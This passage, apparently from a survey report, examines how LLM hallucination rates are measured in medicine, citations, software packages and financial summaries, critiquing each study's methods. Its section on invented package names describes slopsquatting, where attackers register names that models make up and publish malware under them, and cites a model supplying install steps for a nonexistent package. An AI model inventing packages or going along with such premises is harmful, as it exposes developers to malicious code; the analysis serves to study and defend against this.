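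Most of the errors were small changes to real recommendations. Of the 59 distinct hallucinations, 25 gave a wrong number, and 22 got the strength, direction or grade of a recommendation wrong. The verifier accepted one answer that described a treatment as firmly recommended when the guideline's wording was only that doctors "should consider" it.

False alarms can also introduce errors if a system acts on them. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite the rejected claims. Of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had wrongly rejected, 15 were wrong after the rewrite.

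### Guidelines from other years and countries

The 37 claims that followed another version of a guideline would have passed a check against that version. The result also depends on which country's guideline is used. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares guidelines on osteoporosis, which draw on the same international research. To find people at high risk of fractures, the American guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a risk calculator with about ten variables. German-speaking countries use a different tool with more than 50. If a doctor in Vienna asks which tool to use and a model's answer is FRAX, that answer matches the American guideline but not the local one.

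*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mainly on American medical text may follow American practice by default. A test based on American guidelines would mark such answers correct and so fail to detect this tendency.

*Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* compares answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force. In tests where the human raters agreed on the verdict, 55.1% of answers matched in the first round and 67.7% in the second. Results for the three models tested in both rounds barely changed, so the improvement came from a different mix of models. An answer that doesn't match may still be good advice by another country's standards.

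The choice of guidelines can also affect which model scores best. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), GPT-5 named the right guideline document more often than DeepSeek and Qwen models did for most countries and organisations, but not for mainland China. No model named the right document more than 60% of the time for any country or organisation. Researchers can avoid some ambiguity by putting the country and date in each question, so that a checker knows which guideline applies.

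### Whether the cited source supports the claim

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, a system that tests whether the web pages a model cites support its medical statements. Its developers put 1,200 questions to five models and used GPT-4 as the verifier. On statements that physicians had reviewed, GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

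The best system tested was GPT-4 with web search. About 30% of its statements had no support in any source it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. In one answer, it recommended starting a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, at 360 joules. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less current. The recommended dose may still be correct for monophasic defibrillators, which are an older type.

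Only 30% of this system's answers to questions based on a Reddit medical forum were fully supported. Stanford HAI concludes that models do worst for the patients who may need them most. That may be true, but good sources may also be harder to find for forum questions, which often lack a clear answer and involve several areas of medicine.

These results are from early 2024. For Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, the corpus is PubMed. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions using seven citation formats. For the existence check, a program looked up each citation in PubMed. For the support check, a small model trained for the purpose compared the claim with the article's title and abstract. The last two columns cover only citations that matched an article:

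| Citation format | Citations that matched an article | Claims without support, GPT-4o | Claims without support, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five standard reference styles | 45–83% | 43–56% | 45–53% |
| DOI, an article's permanent identifier | Less than half | Over 80% | 48% |
| PubMed number | 100% | 96% | 86% |

All of the PubMed numbers belonged to real articles, but almost none of those articles supported the claims they were cited for. PubMed assigns these numbers in order, so a made-up number usually belongs to a real article. GPT-5 cited one such number for a claim about skin moisturisers, but the article was about imaging in keyhole surgery.

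With standard reference styles, a claim made by GPT-5 was about as likely to be unsupported as one made by GPT-4o. GPT-5 made 19 to 36 claims per answer, depending on the format, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o, so its answers contained more supported claims and more unsupported ones.

The rates are approximate because the verifier matched human labels on only about 75% of the citations in the dataset that supplied the questions. It also checked claims only against abstracts, so it could reject a claim that the full article supports.

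Jin and colleagues used the same verifier to check guidelines themselves. From guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025, they collected about 57,000 statements that each cited a single article. The verifier marked about 5% of the statements as contradicting the article they cited. Two people reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32. If that share holds for the rest of the marked statements, about 1.5% of all the statements contradict their source.

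One guideline claims that exercise before a knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The trial it cites found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. A model that repeats the guideline's claim would pass a check against the guideline but fail one against the trial.

A supported claim can also rest on weak evidence. The knee trial was a pilot study, but the verifier would have given a claim that matched it the same verdict as one backed by a large trial. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not assess study quality. *When fluency outpaces provenance* proposes that, after asking whether a source exists and supports the claim, checkers also ask whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. To answer that, they have to consider the study's design, age and population. Guidelines help by grading the evidence, so checkers can compare a model's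 wording with the grade.

### Patient records

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks text about a patient against that patient's medical record. It is unrelated to the claim-extraction method of the same name by Liu, Zhang and colleagues.

To test it, the researchers took the records of 100 patients from a public database of intensive care notes. They used two summaries of each hospital stay, one written by a Llama model and one by doctors. In one case, the model wrote that the patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the record showed that doctors had inserted it for a procedure.

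Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements from the summaries as supported, not supported or not addressed. "Not supported" covered both contradictions and statements that were only partly right. The table shows how often the clinicians agreed about individual claims:

| Claims | Model-written summaries | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.5% | 73.3% |
| Those that at least one clinician marked "not supported" | 34.0% | 33.2% |

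When three people split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so pairwise agreement is 33%. The second row therefore suggests that when one clinician marked a claim as wrong, at least one of the others usually disagreed. These claims determine the hallucination rate.

Agreement was lower for the doctors' summaries partly because the doctors knew things that weren't in the database. They had talked to the patients and seen notes from other wards, so some of their true statements had no support in the available record.

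On the model-written summaries, the system agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. The paper suggests that the system outperforms the average clinician, since clinicians agreed with each other on only 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. But people usually agree less with another individual than with a consensus, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. If nearly all disagreements were two-to-one splits, each clinician would have matched the majority on about 94% of claims and 92% of sentences. Those figures slightly favour the clinicians, because each one's own label helped form the majority. The system was probably about as good as a clinician on sentences, with little sign that it was better.

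This kind of check treats the record as true. Chung and colleagues point out that records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text copied from earlier notes. Even if a later note corrects a mistake, the search can still return the earlier note.

AI-written notes can add errors of their own. For *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted possible diagnoses that were meant to be unsupported into patient records and had models summarise them. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and found ten cases in which a summary repeated an inserted diagnosis, always as a possibility. A check against the altered record could accept all ten. The clinician also judged that only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses were unsupported.

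The opposite problem arises when a note contains a reasonable medical inference. If a record mentions fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung, a doctor might write "probable pneumonia" although nobody had used the word. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict groundedness checks do not distinguish such inferences from fabrication.

### What an answer leaves out

Checking the claims in a model's summary can't reveal what the summary omits. Every statement in it can be true even if it leaves out a drug allergy.

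Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, checked clinical notes for both hallucinations and omissions. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two clinicians compared each sentence of a note with the transcript to find hallucinations. To find omissions, they checked whether the note covered each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

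| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Checking only the sentences in the notes would have missed most of the major errors.

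The averages also combine 18 versions of the instructions and workflow, whose results varied widely. One version, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes. The two best versions produced one and two major hallucinations. The researchers were improving prompts for their own product and conclude that the best versions made fewer errors than people do. Their figure for people, about one error and four omissions per note, comes from an earlier study that did not assess how harmful the errors were.

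According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in the model, the type of document and the way hallucinations are judged could explain much of that range. For example, *CuraView* (2026) reports that 29.2% of sentences were hallucinated in 25 hospital discharge summaries written by Meditron-7B, an older medical model. An automatic detector made those judgements without a doctor's review.

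Finding omissions in medical advice requires a list of what a good answer should include, because there is no transcript to compare the advice with. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides such lists for 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists. For a simple urinary infection, appropriate actions might include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, while prescribing opioids would be harmful.

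Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 counts as a harmful error, and so does leaving out an action rated 7 to 9. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action a rating at the extreme end of the scale.

The study's main results cover 20 language models and four medical tools that search for sources. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four medical tools had the lowest error rates.

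Doing nothing at all would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, although a blank answer contains no hallucinations.

These rates may overstate the danger to patients. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Even so, leaving omissions out of the score would hide most severe errors.

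Omissions can also change how models compare. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what a model recommends separately from the harm of what it leaves out. Higher numbers mean more harm:

| Model | Harm from recommendations | Harm from omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.2 scored much better than Mistral on its recommendations but worse on its omissions. Opus also graded the answers, so its own scores deserve some caution.

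### Keywords and severity in chest X-rays

Most hallucination rates give a harmless error the same weight as a dangerous one. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) scored the same kind of output with and without a measure of harm. They gave six AI models 856 chest X-rays and three tasks for each: describe the image, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and suggest possible diagnoses.

The first scoring method was a keyword search. A program looked in each answer for 12 possible findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and recognised negations like "no evidence of". It compared the results with labels taken from the radiologist's report. An answer counted as hallucinated if it added a finding or left one out. The method could detect omissions because the list of findings was fixed.

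For the second method, Gemini used the labels, the full report and the answer to rate the severity of each error from 1 to 3. A 3 meant the error could lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding. If a model wrongly reports a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), a doctor might insert a chest tube that the patient doesn't need.

The table leaves out GPT-5.1, because its severity figures did not come from the Gemini judge:

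| Model | Answers with any error, by keywords | Answers with a severe error, by judge |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 43.0% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 80.2% |

LLaVA-NeXT had the second-lowest hallucination rate by keyword search but the second-highest rate of severe errors. Its severe-error rate is higher than its keyword rate, so the judge must have found severe errors in answers that the keyword search had passed. The search doesn't detect whether a model placed a finding on the wrong side of the chest or drew a false conclusion from it.

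LLaVA-NeXT also benefited from answering "yes" by default, because "yes" was the right answer to 79% of the yes-or-no questions. Its error rate on them was only 20.9%, although it was no better than chance at telling whether a finding was present.

The severity scores have problems too. On 210 answers that people had also labelled, the judge caught 171 of the 172 with hallucinations but wrongly flagged 34 of the 38 without any. Its severity ratings were within one point of the human ratings 97.1% of the time, but on a three-point scale, ratings differ by more than one point only when a 1 is confused with a 3. Gemini also judged its own answers. The severe-error rates are therefore too uncertain to take literally, although they reveal kinds of error that the keyword search could not detect.

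Wang and Li conclude that models hallucinate most severely on normal X-rays. On those images, 51.9% of hallucinations were severe, compared with 27% to 44% on the others. But measured per answer instead of per hallucination, only Gemini's rate of severe errors was highest on normal X-rays.

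## Looking up references, software packages and financial figures

Some claims take far less judgement to check than legal and medical answers do. A program can look up a paper in an index, a software package in a registry, or a revenue figure in a company's accounts. A match shows that an entry exists, but the entry may be a different paper, a malicious package or another year's revenue. A failed lookup may mean that the model invented something, or that the checker extracted the wrong name or searched an incomplete list.

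### Matching a reference to a record

A scholarly reference gives a title, authors, a year, a journal or conference, and often a DOI. The DOI is the quickest part to look up because it should lead to one record. The checker must still compare that record with the rest of the reference, since an invented identifier can belong to an unrelated article, as many PubMed numbers in medical answers did. Without a DOI, the checker searches for the title and compares the authors and year of the closest results with those in the reference.

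In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write roughly 108,000 computer science references from memory. They checked each part of a reference against OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, then had another model search the web for references that failed. Models got authors wrong far more often than titles or years. When the strongest model wrote 15 references at a time, 40% of the titles and 13% of the author lists were right, and 8% of the references were right in every part. Its hallucination rate is 60% if only the title has to be right and 92% if every part does.

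Other studies use rules between these extremes. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which checks papers from computational linguistics conferences, a reference fails if no such paper exists or if at least two key details are wrong. A real title with invented authors would pass if the other details were right. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) does not count an incomplete reference as a hallucination if the details given are correct and identify a real work.

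### Fabricated references in four academic fields

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared fields by asking ten small and mid-sized models for papers on 101 topics. The models had no search tool. A program looked up their 69,557 references in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and reported these hallucination rates:

| Field | Hallucinated references |
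|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedicine | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

Naser attributes the order to training data. AI researchers post much of their work online as free preprints, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so models have probably seen fewer structural engineering papers. This is plausible, but the same order could appear if the check failed to recognise more of the real references in some fields than in others.

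The program gave each reference a score out of 100:

*score = 60T + 20A + 20Y*

Here *T* is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. *A* and *Y* measure how well the authors and the year match. A score of 80 or more counted as "confirmed" and 65 to 79 as "probable". The published hallucination rates include everything below 80, including the probable matches.

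A correct reference can easily score below the pass mark of 80. The full title of *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), a study of invented software packages, contains 14 different words, eight of them only in the subtitle. If a model leaves out the subtitle but gives the right authors and year, the reference scores 60 × 6/14 + 20 + 20, or about 66. A reference with the exact title, the right year and entirely invented authors scores 80 and passes.

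To test the program, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each band. It found all 75 of the confirmed references, 71 of the 75 probable ones, and eight of the 75 with lower scores. Probable matches made up 58% of the references that the study counts as hallucinated, so weighting the bands by these results lowers the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to about 17%. The results also imply that the program confirmed only about 70% of the real references.

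Suppose that the models invented 17% of their references in every field. The published rates would then appear if the program had confirmed these shares of the real references:

| Field | Published rate | Real references confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% | 88% |
| Biomedicine | 39.4% | 73% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% | 70% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% | 60% |

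The choice of databases probably caused some difference of this kind. Naser used CrossRef as the main source, and added OpenAlex for its open-access papers and preprints and Semantic Scholar for its computer science and biomedical papers. These additions probably helped most in the two fields with the lowest rates. Structural engineers also rely on design codes and technical reports, which such databases are less likely to hold.

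But missing records probably don't explain the whole range. A probable match needs a similar title in a database, so when the program rejected a real reference, it was usually because the matching was strict. It isn't obvious why strict matching would reject so many more references in structural engineering than in AI. The web search results aren't split by field, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the models.

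Reporting each field's rate with probable matches accepted would help. Naser does this for each model, and the range across models shrinks from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%. One model, Kimi K2.5, falls from sixth place to last. The gaps between fields might shrink too.

The field rates also depend on the mix of prompts. By the same scoring, the models hallucinated 74.1% of references when asked for recent papers and 55.0% when asked for influential older ones. Both figures are well above the overall 41.7%, so the total must include easier prompts, presumably those that supplied a list of papers to choose from. Someone who asks a model to recall references from memory will probably see more failures than the field rates suggest.

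### Subtracting the failures from before ChatGPT

Researchers can estimate the effect of database gaps by measuring how many references failed to match before people used language models to write papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The share they could not match was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose, and they count only the excess over the earlier level as hallucinated. In August 2025 that excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv, 0.27% in the medical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science papers.

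These rates are low partly because they cover all references in finished papers, including those that people found themselves. Most initial lookup failures were not caused by hallucination. The first search left 4.9% of references unmatched, and removing non-academic sources and extracting titles more carefully cut this to 1.54%. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports similar problems with extraction, incomplete records and database coverage in current checking tools.

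Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates of hallucinated references in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields, whereas AI had the lowest rate in Naser's audit. These results can both be right because Naser measured what models write on request, while the rate in published papers also depends on how many authors use models and how carefully they check the output. Across arXiv's subfields, hallucinated references were more common where the wording of abstracts suggested more AI use.

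Subtracting the earlier level removes any gap that stays constant over time, even if the gap is larger in some fields than in others. It would not remove the effect of a change in what authors cite, such as more web pages or reports that the databases do not hold.

### Invented package names

A package is a bundle of code that programmers can install and reuse. Python programmers usually install packages from the Python Package Index, and JavaScript programmers from a registry called npm. A package's name has to match exactly, so a checker can look it up without a similarity score, but it has to identify which names in the code are package names. Import statements give the names of modules, which can differ from package names. For example, the module "rest_framework" comes from the package "djangorestframework".

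Spracklen and colleagues collected package names from install commands in 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages the task needed. Of the resulting 2.23 million package recommendations, 19.7% were for names missing from the registries' January 2024 lists. The rate of missing names averaged 5.2% for commercial models, all versions of GPT, and 21.7% for open models.

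Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same set of prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was close to the commercial models at 4.8%. The comparison with 2024 is loose, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models to list packages.

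The first versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1%, because they used an old list of packages and treated module names as package names. In November 2026, Churilov checked every name against the live registries. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count changed as follows:

| Mentions | Number |
|---|---|
| First counted as invented | 1,394 |
| Module names of real packages | −189 |
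| Packages that already existed when the model named them | −51 |
| Names that the registries' rules forbid | −44 |
| Unresolved names and a spelling variant | −12 |
| Still counted as invented | 1,098 |

Python's standard library can also cause false alarms, because its modules come with the language and do not have to be in the registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), treating these modules as packages would have raised the average hallucination rate of eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%, an increase that can exceed the total rate of a good model.

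The denominator also changes the ranking. Of Churilov's five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest hallucination rate per package mentioned (5.0%) but the lowest per answer (2.2%), partly because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Leaving out those prompts raises its rate per answer to about 3.1%, which puts it third.

### When someone registers an invented name

Anyone can publish a package under an unused name. If a model recommends a nonexistent package and someone later registers that name, the same answer will pass the registry check, although the model has not become more accurate. Attackers can find names that models invent and publish malware under them, a practice called slopsquatting.

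In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user asks for help with a nonexistent JavaScript package for loading settings from a file, and 16 of 17 models go along with the request. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplies an install command, configuration options and a security tip. If an attacker registered the package's name, a developer who followed the instructions would install the attacker's code.

Models also repeat the package names they invent, which makes the names easier to predict. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. In Churilov's study, all five models invented the same 104 names, so agreement between models does not prove that a package is real.

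Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 package names that the five models invented. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Researchers or companies may have registered some of the others to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov counted a package name as invented if the package was newer than the model's answer, so that later registrations would not hide hallucinations. This does not catch names that someone registered before the answer, perhaps because an older model had invented them. Spracklen and colleagues therefore treat their own rates as lower limits.

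A package's presence in the registry does not show that it is safe. Its age, publisher and number of downloads are better evidence. If someone created the package after the model's training data ended, the model cannot have learned about it without a search tool. Developers could also allow only packages from a curated list, but someone has to keep the list up to date, and it would exclude many legitimate new packages.

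### Functions and arguments

A model can name a real package and still hallucinate by calling a function that the package does not contain, or by giving a function an argument that the function does not accept. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026), one model used CountVectorizer, a real tool for counting words, but invented an option called "punctuation_pattern". A registry check would pass this code. Depending on the model and test set, 8.1% to 40% of answers used features that the library did not have. The six models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3, so newer models may do better.

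The corpus for checking code is a machine-readable description of each library's functions and the arguments they accept. A static analysis tool compares the code with this description without running the code. Such tools caught between 14% and 85% of the library hallucinations. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) reports that its method, which similarly checks code against documentation, raises fewer false alarms than language models acting as judges.

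Static analysis tools miss errors when the description lacks detail. For example, one model gave a list of pairs to a NumPy function that requires a simple list of items to choose from. The tools accepted the code because the description did not specify the shape of the list. Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 600 hallucinations by hand and estimated that static analysis could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of them, depending on the test set.

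The tools also sometimes flagged faulty code for the wrong reason. In one test set, they flagged 57% of the sampled hallucinations but identified the actual problem in only 38%. In another, the figures were 19% and 4%. A programmer who followed these warnings could change a correct line and leave the error in place.

Libraries change, so the result of the check can also depend on the version. One of the paper's examples of an invented argument is "use_line_collection", in a function that draws charts, but earlier versions of that library accepted it. A checker that compares code only against the current version would flag the argument as a hallucination even if the user had an older version installed.

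Even if every function and argument exists, the program may do the wrong thing. A model asked to sort results from highest to lowest may use a real sorting function that puts the lowest first. Finding that error requires running the code and testing its output.

### Matching a figure to a company's accounts

A claim about a company's accounts combines the company, the item, the period, the unit and the amount. A checker has to match all of them. Take an invented company, Northmoor Tools, whose annual report for 2025 contains this line, in thousands of dollars:

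| | 2025 | 2024 (restated) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 412,640 | 388,120 |

"Restated" means that the company has corrected a figure it published earlier. Northmoor's 2024 report had given that year's revenue as 391,500.

A model asked for Northmoor's 2025 revenue answers "$388.1 million". A program that searches the 2025 report for this amount will find it in the revenue row, but it is the figure for 2024. The 2025 figure is $412.6 million, so the report contradicts the claim. To catch the error, the checker has to read the column heading as well as the row.

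Searching for the number alone gives the wrong result for other claims too:

| Claim | Number in the 2025 report? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $388.1 million in 2025 | Yes, after conversion and rounding | Contradicted, because this is the figure for 2024 |
| Revenue was $412,640 in 2025 | Yes | Contradicted, because the table is in thousands |
| Revenue was about $413 million in 2025 | Only after conversion and rounding | Supported |
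| Revenue grew by 6.3% in 2025 | No | Supported by calculation |
| Revenue was $391.5 million in 2024 | No | Supported by the 2024 report, contradicted by the 2025 one |

The growth rate is (412,640 − 388,120) / 388,120, or 6.3%. With the original 2024 figure, it is 5.4%. A study therefore has to specify which report takes precedence, and its checker has to find both inputs and repeat the calculation.

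The rounding rule should follow the precision of the claim. "$413 million" is right if the exact figure lies between $412.5 million and $413.5 million. A fixed tolerance of 1% would also match $413 million with $409 million, a difference that normal rounding could not produce.

### Made-up figures in financial summaries

Models can also add figures to a summary when the source contains none. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tested a small Mistral model before and after fine-tuning (further training) on financial material. One fine-tuned version learned from 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another also trained on financial questions and calculation exercises. Each model summarised 160 synthetic texts and 80 excerpts from 10-Ks, the annual reports that companies file with the US securities regulator.

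They sorted unsupported statements by how hard they are to detect:

- Level 1 is an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which a program can find by looking for currency signs and codes.
- Level 2 is an amount without a currency, such as "3.3 billion", which a program has to extract and compare with the source.
- Level 3 is a claim about quantities that gives no amount, such as "maintained stable debt levels". It also includes unsupported percentages. A checker has to understand the sentence to judge it.

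A summary could count at more than one level:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% instead of 90.8%, but the detailed results support the lower figure.

Some of these rates include false alarms. On the 40 filing excerpts that contained amounts, the detector flagged 35% of the original model's summaries at level 1, but a manual check showed that the model had copied the amounts correctly. Most of the level 3 flags were on faithful paraphrases. Similar false alarms could inflate the fine-tuned models' rates on those excerpts.

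The 40 filing excerpts without amounts provide better evidence, because any amount in their summaries must come from outside the excerpt. The original model added a currency amount to one of the 40 summaries, the model trained on financial writing added one to 36, and the model with calculation training added one to 28. One excerpt, from the chipmaker Nvidia, reported only that data-centre revenue had grown by 142%. Both fine-tuned models added company revenue of USD 1.3 billion and gave the company's growth as 13% and 11%.

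The fine-tuned models seem to have memorised phrases from their training examples. The model trained only on financial writing included "Operating cash flow of USD" in 97% of its summaries, whatever the source was about. The rates may not apply to larger commercial systems, because the training sets were small and partly synthetic and the model had only 7 billion parameters.

Li and Liu conclude that calculation training makes hallucination worse, but their results by type of text support this less clearly. The increase at level 1 comes entirely from synthetic texts with amounts, where the hallucination rate rose from 58.8% to 95.0%. On real filings, the rate fell from 90% to 70% for excerpts without amounts and from 90% to 85% for excerpts with amounts.

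The level 2 check can also miss an invented amount that happens to match an unrelated number in the source, and this is more likely in longer documents. Suppose a checker compares only the first three digits and ignores units, and all 900 possible combinations are equally common. A random figure would then match at least one number about 0.6% of the time in an excerpt with five numbers, and about 89% of the time in a filing with 2,000.

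## Comparing hallucination rates across fields

Published hallucination rates range from about 1% for one legal system to over 90% for citations written from memory. These figures come from different models, questions, units and reference sources, so they can't show whether models hallucinate more in some fields than in others. Studies that tested the same models in several fields provide better evidence.

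### The same models in law, research and medicine

HalluHard, whose verifier reads whole documents, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. Fan and colleagues took most of the legal questions from the test of commercial research tools by Magesh and colleagues, and had a language model write 50 more from past Californian bar exams. One is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had planned to be in a distant city that day. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers had more than 1,000 citations, and the other half had 5 to 30. GPT-5-mini also wrote the medical questions, using published guidelines such as those of NICE, which advises the health service in England.

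Each conversation has three turns. After the model's first answer, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, then does so again. The instruction to cite sources comes with every question, including the follow-ups. For law, research and medicine, the researchers ran 100 conversations per field and drew up to five claims from each answer, so each rate rests on at most 1,500 claims. These are some of the claim-level rates:

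| Model | Law | Research | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% |

Without web search, all 15 model configurations had a lower hallucination rate in law than in research or medicine, by at least 18 percentage points. With web search, Claude's rates in research and medicine fell below its rate in law, though the difference was small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2 still hallucinated least in law, but the gap shrank from about 40 points to between 13 and 17.

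All these models came out between August and December 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The hallucination rates are therefore out of date, and the order of the fields may be too, since adding one tool changed that order for Claude.

The programming results don't belong in the same table as the other fields' results because they are rates per answer, not per claim. An answer may define its own functions, so looking up each function separately would produce false alarms. GPT-5-mini therefore checked each answer as a whole and flagged it if it contained at least one nonexistent package, function or argument. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 25.7% of answers without web search and 29.0% with it. If errors were independent, a rate of 25.7% for answers that each used ten packages and functions would correspond to about 3% per item, and a rate of 44.8% per legal claim would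 put at least one hallucination in about 95% of answers with five claims. HalluHard's overall averages, including the 30.2% for Claude with web search, mix per-answer and per-claim rates.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how many claims failed the existence check and how many failed the support check. Subtracting the wrong references from all hallucinated claims leaves those with a correct reference that did not support them:

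| Model | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported content | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

With web search, both models gave far fewer wrong references. The share of claims with a correct reference but unsupported content fell by half for Claude and barely changed for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs, the main format for many papers. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from citing pages that are easier to read.

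### What besides the field could explain the gap

The three sets of questions differ in difficulty. Bar exam questions test rules that every law student learns, whereas half of the research questions come from papers that few people have cited. A legal set built from obscure trial court decisions might have reversed the order, since Dahl and colleagues found that models did much worse on those than on Supreme Court cases.

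Hallucination rates also vary by type of claim within a field. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every mention of a law or a precedent in models' exam answers. The hallucination rate was 14.8% for laws and 66.9% for precedents. At those rates, the overall rate would be 25% if a fifth of the mentions were precedents and 46% if three fifths were. The same models could therefore score 21 points apart on two legal tests, one mostly about statutes and the other mostly about cases.

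Hallucination rates also change differently by field as a conversation continues. In law, research and medicine, HalluHard's rates rose in later turns, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers to research questions reappeared in later turns, depending on the model. In programming, the rate fell because users' requests narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

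A stricter verifier in some fields could also produce a gap, but probably not one this large. Suppose Claude without search hallucinated equally often in law and medicine, and the verifier caught 95% of hallucinations in both. If the verifier wrongly flagged 10% of sound legal claims, the true rate would be 41% after correcting for its errors. To produce the reported 85.6% in medicine, it would then have to flag 79% of sound medical claims. A verifier that strict would also have flagged most of Claude's medical claims with web search, but it flagged only 29.2%. Strictness and gaps in coverage may still explain some of the difference, because search may have led Claude to sources that the verifier could read more easily.

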